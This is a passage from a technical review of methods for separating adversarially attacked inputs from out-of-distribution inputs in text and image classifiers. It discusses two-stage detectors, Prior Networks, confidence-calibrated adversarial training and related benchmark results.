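If this is right, the early layers may be detecting a different style more than an unknown class. The results for the two sets of film reviews also suggest this, because layer 2 separated short reviews from long ones almost perfectly, although the classifier has a valid label for both. The study did not test texts on a new topic in a familiar style. An article about gardening, written like the rest of AG-News, might look quite normal at layer 2.

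### How the two-stage detector works

The detector uses the difference in depth. The first stage computes the Gaussian score at layer 2 and labels the text OOD if the score is too low. If the text passes, the second stage computes the maximum softmax probability and labels the text adversarial if that is too low. Text that passes both stages counts as in-distribution.

Suppose the classifier has learned to label long film reviews. For simplicity, the first stage here uses the squared Mahalanobis distance at layer 2 and rejects anything above 850. The second stage rejects any confidence below 0.97. (These numbers are invented.)

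| Text | Squared distance at layer 2 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary long film review | 740 | 0.998 | Passes both stages: in-distribution |
| A long film review with a few synonyms swapped | 760 | 0.74 | Fails the second stage: adversarial |
| A news report about interest rates | 1,900 | 0.99 | Fails the first stage: OOD |

The second stage works only if the first has already removed the OOD texts. On its own, the second stage would accept the news report as a film review, because the report has a confidence of 0.99. If the confidence had been 0.60, the second stage would have classified it as an attack. Chiang and Lee found that confidence on OOD texts ranges from much lower than on ordinary texts to about the same, depending on the datasets.

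With BERT, the first stage separated OOD texts from the other two groups with an AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00, and it did worst when the classifier's subject was news. The second stage separated adversarial texts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98. The RoBERTa results were similar or slightly better, at 0.92 to 1.00 for the first stage and 0.78 to 0.99 for the second.

Chiang and Lee describe confidence as a simpler detector that is as powerful as Yoo and colleagues' detector, which fits a Gaussian to last-layer features after removing outliers. This is true for the TextFooler and PWWS attacks. Against TF-adj on IMDB, however, confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 with BERT, compared with 0.987 for the older detector in a similar test. Against BAE on AG-News, the AUROC was 0.89 for confidence and 0.969 for the older detector.

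The choice of ordinary texts probably also improved the second stage's results. Most were the original versions of other successfully attacked texts, and the benchmark attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. The test therefore contained few, if any, of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. These tend to have low confidence, so the second stage would report many of them as attacks in real use.

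### Both stages together

The second-stage figures above assume that the first stage catches every OOD text, which Chiang and Lee call reasonable given the high AUROCs. In an appendix, they test the whole detector on the BERT classifiers without this assumption. They set each threshold to reject the lowest-scoring 5% of a separate set of ordinary texts, which requires no examples of anomalies. The table shows how often the detector chose the right group out of three. Each range covers the three OOD datasets.

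| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83–91% | 76–81% | 75–82% |
| PWWS | 81–91% | 71–76% | 66–74% |
| BAE | 78–89% | 62–67% | 53–63% |
| TF-adj | 63–72% | 85–92% | 55–70% |

Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time when the groups are equal in size, so the detector clearly works to some extent. But the highest figure, 92% for TF-adj on SST-2, means little. That attack rarely succeeded, so the test contained only 40 adversarial texts and 500 of each other kind. A detector could have scored 96% without ever reporting an attack.

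The other figures allow a rough estimate of how many attacks the detector caught. Two thresholds that each reject 5% of ordinary texts should let 90% to 95% of those texts through. For the IMDB classifier with news articles as the OOD data, the first stage was almost perfect, so nearly all the remaining errors must be on attacks. An overall accuracy of 91% then means the detector correctly identified about 80% of the TextFooler examples, and 72% means it identified only about a quarter of the TF-adj ones.

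The worst result was for the AG-News classifier with restaurant reviews and BAE. By the same arithmetic, an accuracy of 53% means that the detector classified only about a third of the anomalies correctly, although the AUROCs of its two stages were 0.87 and 0.89. The stages' errors add up, and a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a fixed threshold. Better thresholds might help, as Chiang and Lee point out, but choosing them would require examples of the anomalies. Rejecting 5% to 10% of ordinary texts is also a bigger problem when anomalies are rare than it appears in this test, where the groups were the same size.

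### Attacks that continue after the label changes

The second stage works because the classifier tends to be unsure about attacked texts. Its confidence is low because these attacks, like some attacks on images, stop as soon as the label changes. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that adversarial texts don't have to produce low confidence, since a classifier can be wrong and very confident.

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested "far-boundary" attacks, which keep replacing words until the classifier reaches a set confidence in the wrong label, 0.9 for most datasets. They chose these levels so that the classifier's average confidence would be about the same on attacked texts as on natural ones. That removes most of what the second stage relies on, and they report that the maximum softmax probability became a much worse detector.

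The extra confidence reduced the quality of the attacked texts only slightly. People rated how well the texts kept their original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. On SST-2, the ratings were 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. On Yelp reviews, they were 4.11 and 4.08. Grammatical errors also increased only slightly.

The Gaussian detector from the benchmark also got worse, but it still did better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.85. The paper's description of it as "worse than random guess" is too harsh. That description refers to the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector scored between 0.31 and 0.48, and a coin toss would score 0.50, but a coin toss would also flag half of all ordinary texts. If the detector's threshold flagged 10% of them, as in the paper's main tests, these scores mean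 that it caught about 20% to 35% of the attacks.

Yoo and colleagues had already tried a similar attack on IMDB and found a smaller effect, with their detector's AUROC falling by about 0.03 to 0.05. When they simulated an attacker with full access to the model, the attacks got past the detector, but the texts had more grammatical errors and were less similar to the originals, so a person or a different detector might notice them. It seems much harder to disguise a text's last-layer features than to raise the classifier's confidence. Chiang and Lee considered last-layer features for their second stage, but chose confidence because it usually detected the benchmark attacks better and needed fewer parameters. Against a stronger attacker, last-layer features might have been better.

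Yin and colleagues propose another replacement for confidence. Their detector hides random words and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls, then switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the probabilities vary. For example, hiding words might lower the classifier's confidence from 95% to an average of 60% on an attacked review, but only from 99% to 93% on an ordinary one. The detector kept more than 90% of its performance against far-boundary attacks. It is an obvious candidate for the second stage, but the tests did not include OOD texts, and hiding words might also make the label of an unfamiliar text unstable.

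Chiang and Lee did not test an adaptive attack, though they note that a malicious user could craft stronger attacks to get past the detector. This was normal for the field. According to *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021), earlier detectors of adversarial text had been tested only against attackers who did not know about them. An adaptive attack on the two-stage detector looks fairly easy, because synonym swaps already leave the layer-2 features looking normal. The attacker only has to continue the attack until the confidence exceeds the second threshold.

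Other attacks might end up in the wrong group. An attack that misspells words instead of replacing them could look strange from the first layer, because misspellings are rare in the training data. The detector might then label it OOD, and the system would abstain without reporting an attack.

### Would the same design work for images?

There is some evidence that the first stage would let attacks through, as it should. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) tested several OOD detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images attacked with PGD at a budget of 1/255. The detectors generally flagged few of these images as OOD, although 1/255 is a very small budget.

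The second stage would fail against PGD, which makes image classifiers more confident, so it would need a different score. One candidate is Kalita and Singh's measure of how far the features move under mild changes.

The closest counterpart in images, *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024), uses a different second stage. It first compares a picture's features with those of stored prototypes, which are typical training pictures of each class. If the similarity is unusually low, the system passes the picture through a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations, and compares it again. If the cleaned picture resembles a known class, the system reports an attack and uses that class as the label. If the similarity is still low, it treats the picture as belonging to a new class and stores a new prototype.

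This design directly tests whether the input has a correct label to recover, so the same test identifies the kind of input and produces the response to it. But storing new prototypes automatically is risky, because any attack the denoiser fails to clean is stored as a "new class".

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 with two feature extractors, VGG-16 and the newer DINOv2. With DINOv2, it labelled 93% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 98% for the same network without the defence. It labelled 76% to 82% of attacked pictures correctly. To test new classes, they left trucks out of the training. The system recognised 83% of truck pictures as new with DINOv2 and 62% with VGG-16. This is a fairly hard test because trucks look a lot like cars.

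These figures come from separate tests, so they do not give a three-way accuracy. The test of new classes used only trucks, so a system that called every picture new would have scored 100%. The attacks may also have been weak. Without any defence, VGG-16 classified 0.05% of pictures correctly under PGD with a budget of 0.01, but 32% with a budget of 0.3. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a properly run attack should never do worse with it.

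### Identifying the attack

Two other studies try to identify the specific attack. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents a system called DeClaW. It compares the 40,960 values that enter a late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with the usual values for clean pictures, and summarises the differences in 176 numbers, such as how many values are unusually high or low. A second, small network uses these numbers to classify the picture as clean or as the product of one of 11 attacks.

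DeClaW recognised 96% of attacked pictures and 93% of clean ones as such. It could not reliably tell all 11 attacks apart, so Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged the six it confused most often, including Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, into one group and kept the other five separate. DeClaW then identified the correct group about 93% of the time. Merging had raised this accuracy by 21%, so the result depends heavily on choosing the groups after seeing the errors. On CIFAR-100, without further tuning, DeClaW recognised 88% of attacked pictures and 79% of clean ones.

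It is surprising that DeClaW distinguished PGD from the basic iterative method (BIM), because the two are nearly the same algorithm. The 176 numbers may partly reflect settings such as the budget and the number of steps, which an attacker can change. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knows about the system. They also used no OOD pictures. DeClaW has no "none of these" option, so it would have to label an OOD picture, such as one of a cow, as either clean or the product of some attack.

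Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, apply the idea to self-driving cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their detector classifies camera images as benign or as one of three kinds of attack. The first attack uses sound waves to disturb the camera's image stabiliser, which blurs the picture. When the blur affected every frame, one driving system's score fell from 100 to 0.13. The second adds small perturbations that make object detectors report objects that are not there. The third uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

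The detector compares the views from three overlapping cameras, and compares each frame with the previous one, because an attack often makes them inconsistent. It correctly labelled all 4,450 test examples, which came from a route not used in training.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether a method that treats attacks as OOD inputs could identify the kind of input without learning about each attack. They used kernel principal component analysis, which learns how the features of ordinary images vary and checks how well a new image fits that pattern. It recognised every blurred image but put nearly all the others, including the benign ones, in the class for electromagnetic interference. Its overall accuracy was 40%, the same as always answering "benign". Even the coloured strips did not stand out in these features, though they can be easy to see.

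The detector got its perfect score on three known attacks in a simulator, with an attacker who did not know about the detector. The test had no OOD class. The simulated sound attack blurred the images, so the detector might well report an attack when the real cause is a dirty lens. As with the misclassified points on the spheres, the pixels may not show whether anyone caused the problem on purpose.

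### A very small literature

Chiang and Lee wrote in 2022 that they knew of no earlier work on text that dealt with both kinds of anomaly at once, and little has appeared since. The 2024 survey by Karunanayake and colleagues has categories for robust OOD detection and unified robustness, but none for telling adversarial and OOD inputs apart. Newer detectors for both kinds of input generally do not try to distinguish them. *GIT* (2023) evaluates OOD and adversarial images in separate tests, and *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) uses one test to reject both.

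The two-stage detector appears to have no published replication, on text or on images. Of the studies described here, only Chiang and Lee's reports how often a detector chooses correctly among all three groups, and it covers only synonym swaps by attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

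## Can a network be trained to respond differently to each kind?

Chiang and Lee's two-stage detector takes its scores from a classifier that was not trained to tell anomalies apart. Training could instead give each kind of input its own target output. For example, a stop sign with a crafted sticker should still produce "stop", ideally with a warning, while a tram-crossing sign should produce no label. Several training methods set a target for attacked or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and a few do so for both. None of the methods described here trains a network to give three different outputs for ordinary, attacked and OOD inputs, though the Prior Network comes close.

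### What adversarial training teaches

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner part attacks each training picture x by finding the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss L the most, usually with a few steps of PGD. The outer part then changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture, which keeps its correct label y. A common variant attacks only half of each batch.

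The adversarial training formula only covers points within ε of a training picture. If a network is trained on road signs, a picture of a cow is far outside that range, so training affects the network's output for it only indirectly. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) gives this as the reason adversarially trained classifiers are robust within the training distribution but not as OOD detectors. Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks also holds for almost any weights, so adversarial training cannot stop these networks' confidence from rising far from the data.

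Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training does little to help a network reject unfamiliar inputs. They used PGD to alter images of random noise so that the network was as confident as possible in any label. They set the confidence threshold to accept 99% of the clean CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly. An ordinary network accepted 83.3% of the altered noise images, and an adversarially trained one accepted 72.5%.

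The protection also drops sharply beyond the budget used in training. At that budget, an L∞ distance of 0.03, the attacks caused errors on 59.9% of the pictures that passed the threshold. Doubling the budget raised this to 90.3%. Stutz and colleagues suspect this happens because training teaches the network to be highly confident everywhere within the budget, and high confidence in "stop" can't sensibly be extended to every picture further away.

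A popular variant called TRADES shows another limitation. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, write its loss as

L = CE(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε} KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean picture. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when the attacked picture produces exactly the same probabilities as the clean one. If training succeeded completely, the car would read every attacked stop sign correctly, but the output would contain no evidence of the attack. To report the attack too, the network needs a training target for attacked pictures that differs from the clean target but keeps the correct label.

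### Prior Networks

Suppose ten separately trained networks classify the same picture. If they all give "stop" a probability of 0.98, the picture is easy. If they all give "stop" and "speed limit" 0.5 each, their matching predictions suggest that the picture is ambiguous. If each is confident in a different label, the picture is probably unlike anything in their training data. Averaging the probabilities would make the last two cases look similar.

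Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed a single network that imitates such an ensemble. Its output describes a whole distribution over possible lists of class probabilities, π = (π₁, …, π_K). They use the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

Dir(π; α) = [Γ(α₀) / Π_c Γ(α_c)] · Π_c π_c^(α_c − 1), with α₀ = Σ_c α_c

Γ is the gamma function, which appears only in the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The network outputs one positive number α_c per class, called a concentration. The sum of the concentrations, α₀, is called the precision. The mean probability of class c is α_c/α₀, and a higher precision makes the distribution narrower around that mean.

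An ordinary classifier already has nearly everything this requires. If α_c = exp(z_c), where z_c is the logit for class c, the mean is the softmax. But ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined, because cross-entropy depends only on the mean. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.936, as do logits of 1, −2 and −3, but the precision is 159 for the first set and 2.9 for the second. The logarithm of the precision is the energy score described earlier. Training a Prior Network in effect makes that score high on familiar pictures and low on unfamiliar ones.

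The spread of the Dirichlet makes it possible to split the uncertainty into two parts:

H(E[π]) = E[H(π)] + I(y, π)

H is entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the mean probabilities. The first term on the right is data uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual lists, which is high when the picture itself is ambiguous. The last term is knowledge uncertainty, the mutual information between the label and π. It is high when the lists differ, as the ten networks' lists did on the unfamiliar picture.

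The next table gives a worked example with three classes. The targets for clean and OOD pictures follow Malinin and Gales's usual settings. The target for attacked pictures is only an illustrative value between those two.

| Picture | Concentrations | Precision | Mean probabilities | Total uncertainty | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.981, 0.010, 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
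| Sign that is equally likely to be stop or speed limit | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.010 | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.009 |
| Attacked stop sign | (11, 1, 1) | 13 | 0.846, 0.077, 0.077 | 0.536 | 0.471 | 0.065 |
| Tram-crossing sign (OOD) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

The ambiguous sign has more total uncertainty than the attacked one, so a detector based on total uncertainty would flag the wrong picture. The ambiguous sign's knowledge uncertainty, however, is almost as low as the clean sign's. "Stop" is still the top class for the attacked sign, but its knowledge uncertainty is eight times the clean sign's, so the car could read the sign and raise an alarm at the same time. For the OOD sign the Dirichlet is flat, so every list of probabilities is equally likely.

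### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Training data contain labels but not concentrations, so Malinin and Gales assign a target Dirichlet to each label by hand, for example (101, 1, 1) for a picture labelled "stop" and (1, 101, 1) for "speed limit". The 2018 version minimised the forward KL divergence, KL(target ‖ network). Their 2019 paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, showed that this goes wrong whenever the labels are uncertain.

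Write β⁽ᶜ⁾ for the target concentrations of class c, and P(c|x) for the share of pictures like x that have label c. Averaged over the labels, the forward loss is

Σ_c P(c|x) · KL(Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ Dir(α)) = KL( Σ_c P(c|x) · Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾) ‖ Dir(α) ) + constant

The effective target is thus a weighted sum of Dirichlets, with a separate peak for each plausible label. For the ambiguous sign, one peak represents near-certainty that it is a stop sign, and the other near-certainty that it is a speed limit sign. The network can output only one Dirichlet, and the forward divergence heavily penalises any output that leaves out one of the peaks, so the output has to spread over both.

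For the ambiguous sign, the best single Dirichlet has concentrations of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its precision is 0.7, compared with 3 for the tram-crossing sign, and its knowledge uncertainty is 0.62, more than twice that of the tram-crossing sign. A network that learned this target perfectly would rate a dirty but familiar sign as less familiar than a sign it had never seen.

The reverse divergence swaps the two arguments:

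Σ_c P(c|x) · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β⁽ᶜ⁾)) = KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(β̄) ) + constant, with β̄ = Σ_c P(c|x) · β⁽ᶜ⁾

The logarithms of the target densities now add, so the densities multiply instead of summing. A weighted product of Dirichlets is another Dirichlet, with averaged concentrations and a single peak. For the ambiguous sign, the concentrations are (51, 51, 1), as in the table above.

Malinin and Gales confirmed the difference on artificial data with three overlapping classes. With forward training, knowledge uncertainty was higher along the boundaries between the classes than outside the data. With reverse training it was low throughout the data and high outside. An odd result in the 2018 paper fits this explanation. When the researchers added strong noise to MNIST digits, the AUROC of knowledge uncertainty for detecting characters from other alphabets fell to 0.22, far worse than chance. (Another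 measure, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet, still reached 0.998.)

Training with the forward loss also made ordinary classification less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward loss, 7.5% with the reverse loss and 8.0% for a standard network. The 2018 version had mostly avoided this by softening the targets and offering cross-entropy as an extra loss. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) later extended the method from labels to numerical predictions, such as the depth of each pixel. It notes that a Prior Network is typically only as accurate as a single network, and so less accurate than a real ensemble.

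### How well Prior Networks detect OOD inputs

A Prior Network needs example outliers in training, as outlier exposure does. The CIFAR-10 network used CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers, and the CIFAR-100 network used Tiny ImageNet. The table compares the AUROC of knowledge uncertainty for the reverse-trained networks with that for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

| Training data | OOD pictures | Prior Network | Ensemble |
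|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.982 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.957 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.848 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 0.765 |

The CIFAR-10 network does well on all three sets. The CIFAR-100 network separates scenes perfectly but is barely better than chance on CIFAR-10. The ensemble does much better there, even though it had no example outliers. Malinin and Gales attribute the CIFAR-100 network's failure to the classifier's limited accuracy and an unsuitable choice of outliers, not to the loss.

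A perfect score next to a near-random one suggests that the network learned some property that Tiny ImageNet shares with the scenes but not with CIFAR-10, possibly something as trivial as how the pictures were resized. Training with a flat target teaches the network to recognise pictures like the example outliers, and this ability may not carry over to other unknown classes.

The output function α_c = exp(z_c) is another weakness, because it lets the precision grow without limit far from the training data, as the energy score can. The Prior Network would then become completely certain. Training on example outliers can prevent this only in the region they cover.

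### Attacked pictures as a training target

Malinin and Gales tried two ways of including attacks in training. In the earlier one, described in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018), they trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers, and CIFAR-10 pictures attacked with FGSM. The attacked pictures counted as additional OOD data and got the same flat target as the outliers, so the network learned only two responses. This makes sense if, as they argue, attacks are a special kind of OOD input that lies off the data manifold. But a flat target also trains a network not to recognize an attacked stop sign as a stop sign.

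They evaluated this network with the joint success rate, which counts an attack as successful only if it both changes the prediction and passes the detector. They set the detector's threshold where this rate equals the share of clean pictures rejected. Against iterative attacks not designed to evade the detector, the joint success rate exceeded 90% for an ordinary network and reached 80% for a Prior Network trained without attacks. For the Prior Network trained with FGSM pictures, it peaked at 15%. OOD detection stayed about the same, with an AUROC of 0.985 for house numbers with or without the FGSM pictures.

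An attack designed to evade detection lowered the AUROC of the Prior Networks by only about 0.10, but this probably understates the drop that a stronger attack would cause. The attack swapped the concentrations of the two most likely classes and searched for an image that would produce the swapped Dirichlet. The 2019 paper reports that this objective is hard to optimise and produces weaker attacks than one that swaps only the class probabilities. The earlier study used the Dirichlet objective against the Prior Networks and the class-probability objective against the other networks.

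In the 2019 experiments, adversarial images had a separate training target, with the correct class set to 2 and every other class to 1, or (2, 1, 1) in the three-class example. The target's mean still favours the correct class, but its precision is very low. Malinin and Gales describe this as a generalisation of adversarial training, because the network learns both to predict the correct class and to give a low-precision output for attacked images.

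They tested it with the stronger attack. If a picture's probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes them 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, which changes the label but not the entropy. The L∞ budget was 30/255, nearly four times the usual 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the attack's joint success rate after 1,000 steps was 0.25 against the Prior Network. It was 0.5, the value for a useless detector, against both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The Prior Network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks computed on one Prior Network failed entirely against another with a different random start.

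A joint success rate of 0.25 is still poor in practice, because by definition the detector then also rejects a quarter of all clean pictures. The comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the adversarially trained network had learned from single-step FGSM attacks, which is weaker than training with PGD. Malinin and Gales conclude that attacking Prior Networks takes more computation. The results support this, but 1,000 gradient steps on a small picture still take little computation.

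### Three targets at once

The 2019 adversarial experiments had no separate OOD target. The list of training settings shows FGSM pictures in place of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet pictures used in the OOD experiments. Across the three papers, Malinin and Gales trained on clean and OOD pictures, on clean and attacked pictures, and on all three kinds with one target for both anomalies. They never trained on all three kinds with separate targets for OOD and attacked pictures.

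Combining the existing targets would give attacked and OOD inputs nearly the same knowledge uncertainty. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, it is 0.035 for the clean target, 0.34 for the attacked target and 0.37 for the flat OOD target. Raising the correct class's value in the attacked target from 2 to 11 would lower its uncertainty to 0.19, roughly midway between the other two, and two thresholds could then separate the three kinds of input.

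A deeper problem for this design is that reverse KL training averages targets wherever the training data overlap. Suppose one in ten pictures of a certain kind is an ordinary stop sign, the other nine are OOD, and the two losses have equal weight. The averaged target is then 0.1 · (101, 1, 1) + 0.9 · (1, 1, 1) = (11, 1, 1), the same as the illustrative target for an attack. An unfamiliar sign that somewhat resembles a stop sign could therefore produce the same output as an attacked stop sign, and near-OOD inputs often resemble a known class in this way.

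The outputs in this design range only from certainty to ignorance, so none is specific to attacks. A second output that means "altered" would fix this. Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class for attacks, and other methods add a class for OOD inputs, so a natural experiment would be to train a network with both. Grosse and colleagues' network mostly detected attacks similar to those in its training, and the combined network would probably have the same weakness.

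### Less confidence as the perturbation grows

Stutz and colleagues use a simpler target that also lies between certainty and ignorance. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become less confident the more an attacker has changed the picture. During training, the attack looks for the perturbation that gives the highest probability to any wrong class. The target for the attacked picture is then

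ỹ = λ · onehot(y) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖_∞ / ε))^ρ

Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct class, K is the number of classes, and ρ sets how quickly the target approaches uniform. The experiments use ρ = 10, which makes this happen quickly. With three classes, the target for the correct class is 0.73 when an attack uses 5% of the budget, 0.57 at 10%, and 0.334 at 50%, which is practically uniform. At test time, the system rejects pictures that it classifies with low confidence.

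A uniform output is easier to extend beyond the budget than a confident one, because it is reasonable almost anywhere in the input space. It also avoids conflicts between classes. In a theoretical example, Stutz and colleagues consider two points exactly ε apart with different labels. Adversarial training requires a confident answer throughout the budget around each point, so the network misclassifies the rarer one. If the other point makes up 70% of the data, the error is 30%. A network trained with CCAT can classify both correctly because the target at the edge of the budget is uniform.

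The researchers tested each network with seven kinds of attack and up to 50 random restarts, and counted a picture as an error if any attempt succeeded. The attacks maximised the network's confidence in the wrong label, so they were adapted to the defence. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean pictures. Every row except the last gives the error rate among accepted pictures. The Mahalanobis detector ran on a different, larger network.

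| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 7.4% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| L∞ attack, budget 0.03 (as in training) | 100% | 59.9% | 68.4% | 94.1% |
| L∞ attack, budget 0.06 | 100% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| L2 attack, budget 2 | 100% | 98.3% | 52.2% | 90.6% |
| Attack on at most 10 pixels | 84.7% | 72.3% | 23.0% | 49.8% |
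| Blur, noise and similar damage | 12.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Share of optimised noise images accepted | 83.3% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

CCAT does better than adversarial training against kinds of attack that neither was trained on, and it loses almost no accuracy on clean pictures. However, it does slightly worse against the attack used in training, where its error rate of 68.4% is too high to count as a solution. On pictures of house numbers, it did better against that attack too, with an error rate of 39.1% compared with 48.3% for adversarial training. Finding the 39.1% took many restarts of the attack. The best single run reached only 23.6%, so a less thorough test would have made CCAT look far safer.

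The last row is the most relevant to novelty. CCAT never trained on noise, yet it rejected every noise image, even after PGD had raised the confidence as far as it could. This doesn't contradict the ReLU theorem, because the noise images stay within the valid range of pixel values. But noise is about as unlike a photograph as an image can be, so the result is only weak evidence that CCAT would reject a tram-crossing sign, which has the same edges, colours and background as the signs in the training data.

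CCAT also gives attacked and far-away inputs the same low confidence, so training makes it a joint detector. For small perturbations the top class may still be correct, but the training target loses most of its label information well before the perturbation reaches the maximum allowed size. A car using CCAT would then be able to detect a problem with the input but not determine whether to stop.

### Recovering one and rejecting the other

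Another group of methods trains the network to classify attacked pictures correctly and keeps a separate score for OOD inputs. This is the main form of what Karunanayake and colleagues call unified robustness. One example in their survey adds a second task to adversarial training, in which the network also predicts whether each attacked picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Networks are worse at predicting the rotation of unfamiliar objects, so the rotation error can be part of the OOD score. According to the survey, the extra task reduced errors under PGD by 5.6% compared with plain adversarial training, and raised the AUROC for OOD pictures by 4.8% compared with the maximum softmax probability.

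Alipour and SeyyedSalehi (2024), in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples*, try to pull attacked pictures back to their original form. Their network is an autoencoder G with a classifier attached to its narrowest layer. After training, they feed the output of the autoencoder back in as its input:

x_{k+1} = G(x_k)

A picture is a fixed point if G leaves it unchanged. It is also an attractor if nearby pictures move towards it with each pass through G. For a function of a single number, this happens when the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 1. If the slope is 0.5, each pass halves the distance to the fixed point, so a perturbation of 0.08 shrinks to 0.01 after three passes.

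To create attractors, the training adds a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel:

L_eigen = ½ · Σ_i Σ_j a_ij²

The two other parts of the loss reward accurate reconstruction and correct classification. At test time, the system compares the input with its final reconstruction and rejects the input as OOD if the correlation between them is below a threshold. An attacked digit should pass because its reconstruction is very similar to it, while a picture of a shoe should be rejected because its reconstruction doesn't look like a shoe.

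The table compares the attractor network with a version of it without the Jacobian penalty. Both networks were tested on MNIST digits as known inputs and Fashion-MNIST clothing images as OOD inputs. FGSM altered both sets of images with a budget of 20/255.

| Measure | Without the penalty | Attractor network |
|---|---|---|
| Digits classified correctly, clean | 98.17% | 88.73% |
| Digits classified correctly, attacked | 27.84% | 87.13% |
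| Digits and clothing told apart, clean | 99.15% | 98.84% |
| Digits and clothing told apart, attacked | 88.84% | 98.48% |

The attractor network's accuracy barely changes under attack, but it is low to begin with for such an easy dataset. Computing the Jacobian is so slow that Alipour and SeyyedSalehi trained this network on only 1,000 digits, compared with 50,000 for the other network. It is therefore unclear how much of the lower initial accuracy comes from the penalty and how much from the smaller training set.

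The bigger concern is that the attack may be too weak. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and the Jacobian penalty makes gradients small and possibly uninformative, so the attack may fail even if successful perturbations exist. The perturbation limit of 20/255, about 0.08, is also only a quarter of the 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used on the same digits. Without tests against PGD or an attack through the whole loop, the results do not show that the digits are robust attractors.

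The study did not use the distance each picture moves, but that distance could provide the missing third answer, much as the denoiser does in UNICAD. A picture that moves a short way and settles on a known digit has probably been altered, while one that moves a long way was probably unfamiliar.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Recent training methods are mostly designed to accept attacked pictures of known classes while rejecting OOD ones. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that flagging an attacked picture of a known class as OOD is a false alarm. Their network, SaGD, learns features in two curved spaces. One is like the surface of a sphere, and the other is hyperbolic, which suits tree-like hierarchies of classes. SaGD trains on attacked pictures with their correct labels, needs no example outliers, and detects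 OOD inputs with a nearest-neighbour score.

Another technique, SaGD, looks for weights around which the loss is flat, because adversarial training tends to produce sharp, uneven losses that are hard to minimise. Its FPR95, averaged over clean pictures and five attacks with a budget of 8/255, was 28% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier method in the comparison, ATD, had 43% and 68%.

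Leaving out parts of the method shows where the gain comes from. The table gives the FPR95 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Two curved spaces only | 21.6% | 82.5% |
| With flat-loss training | 22.8% | 73.2% |
| With attacked pictures | 30.3% | 30.9% |
| With both (SaGD) | 22.5% | 28.7% |

Nearly all the robustness comes from training on attacked pictures. Those pictures also worsen detection on clean inputs, and flat-loss training mainly repairs that damage. If this holds more widely, the conflict Krumpl and colleagues observed between adversarial training and OOD detection may be partly avoidable.

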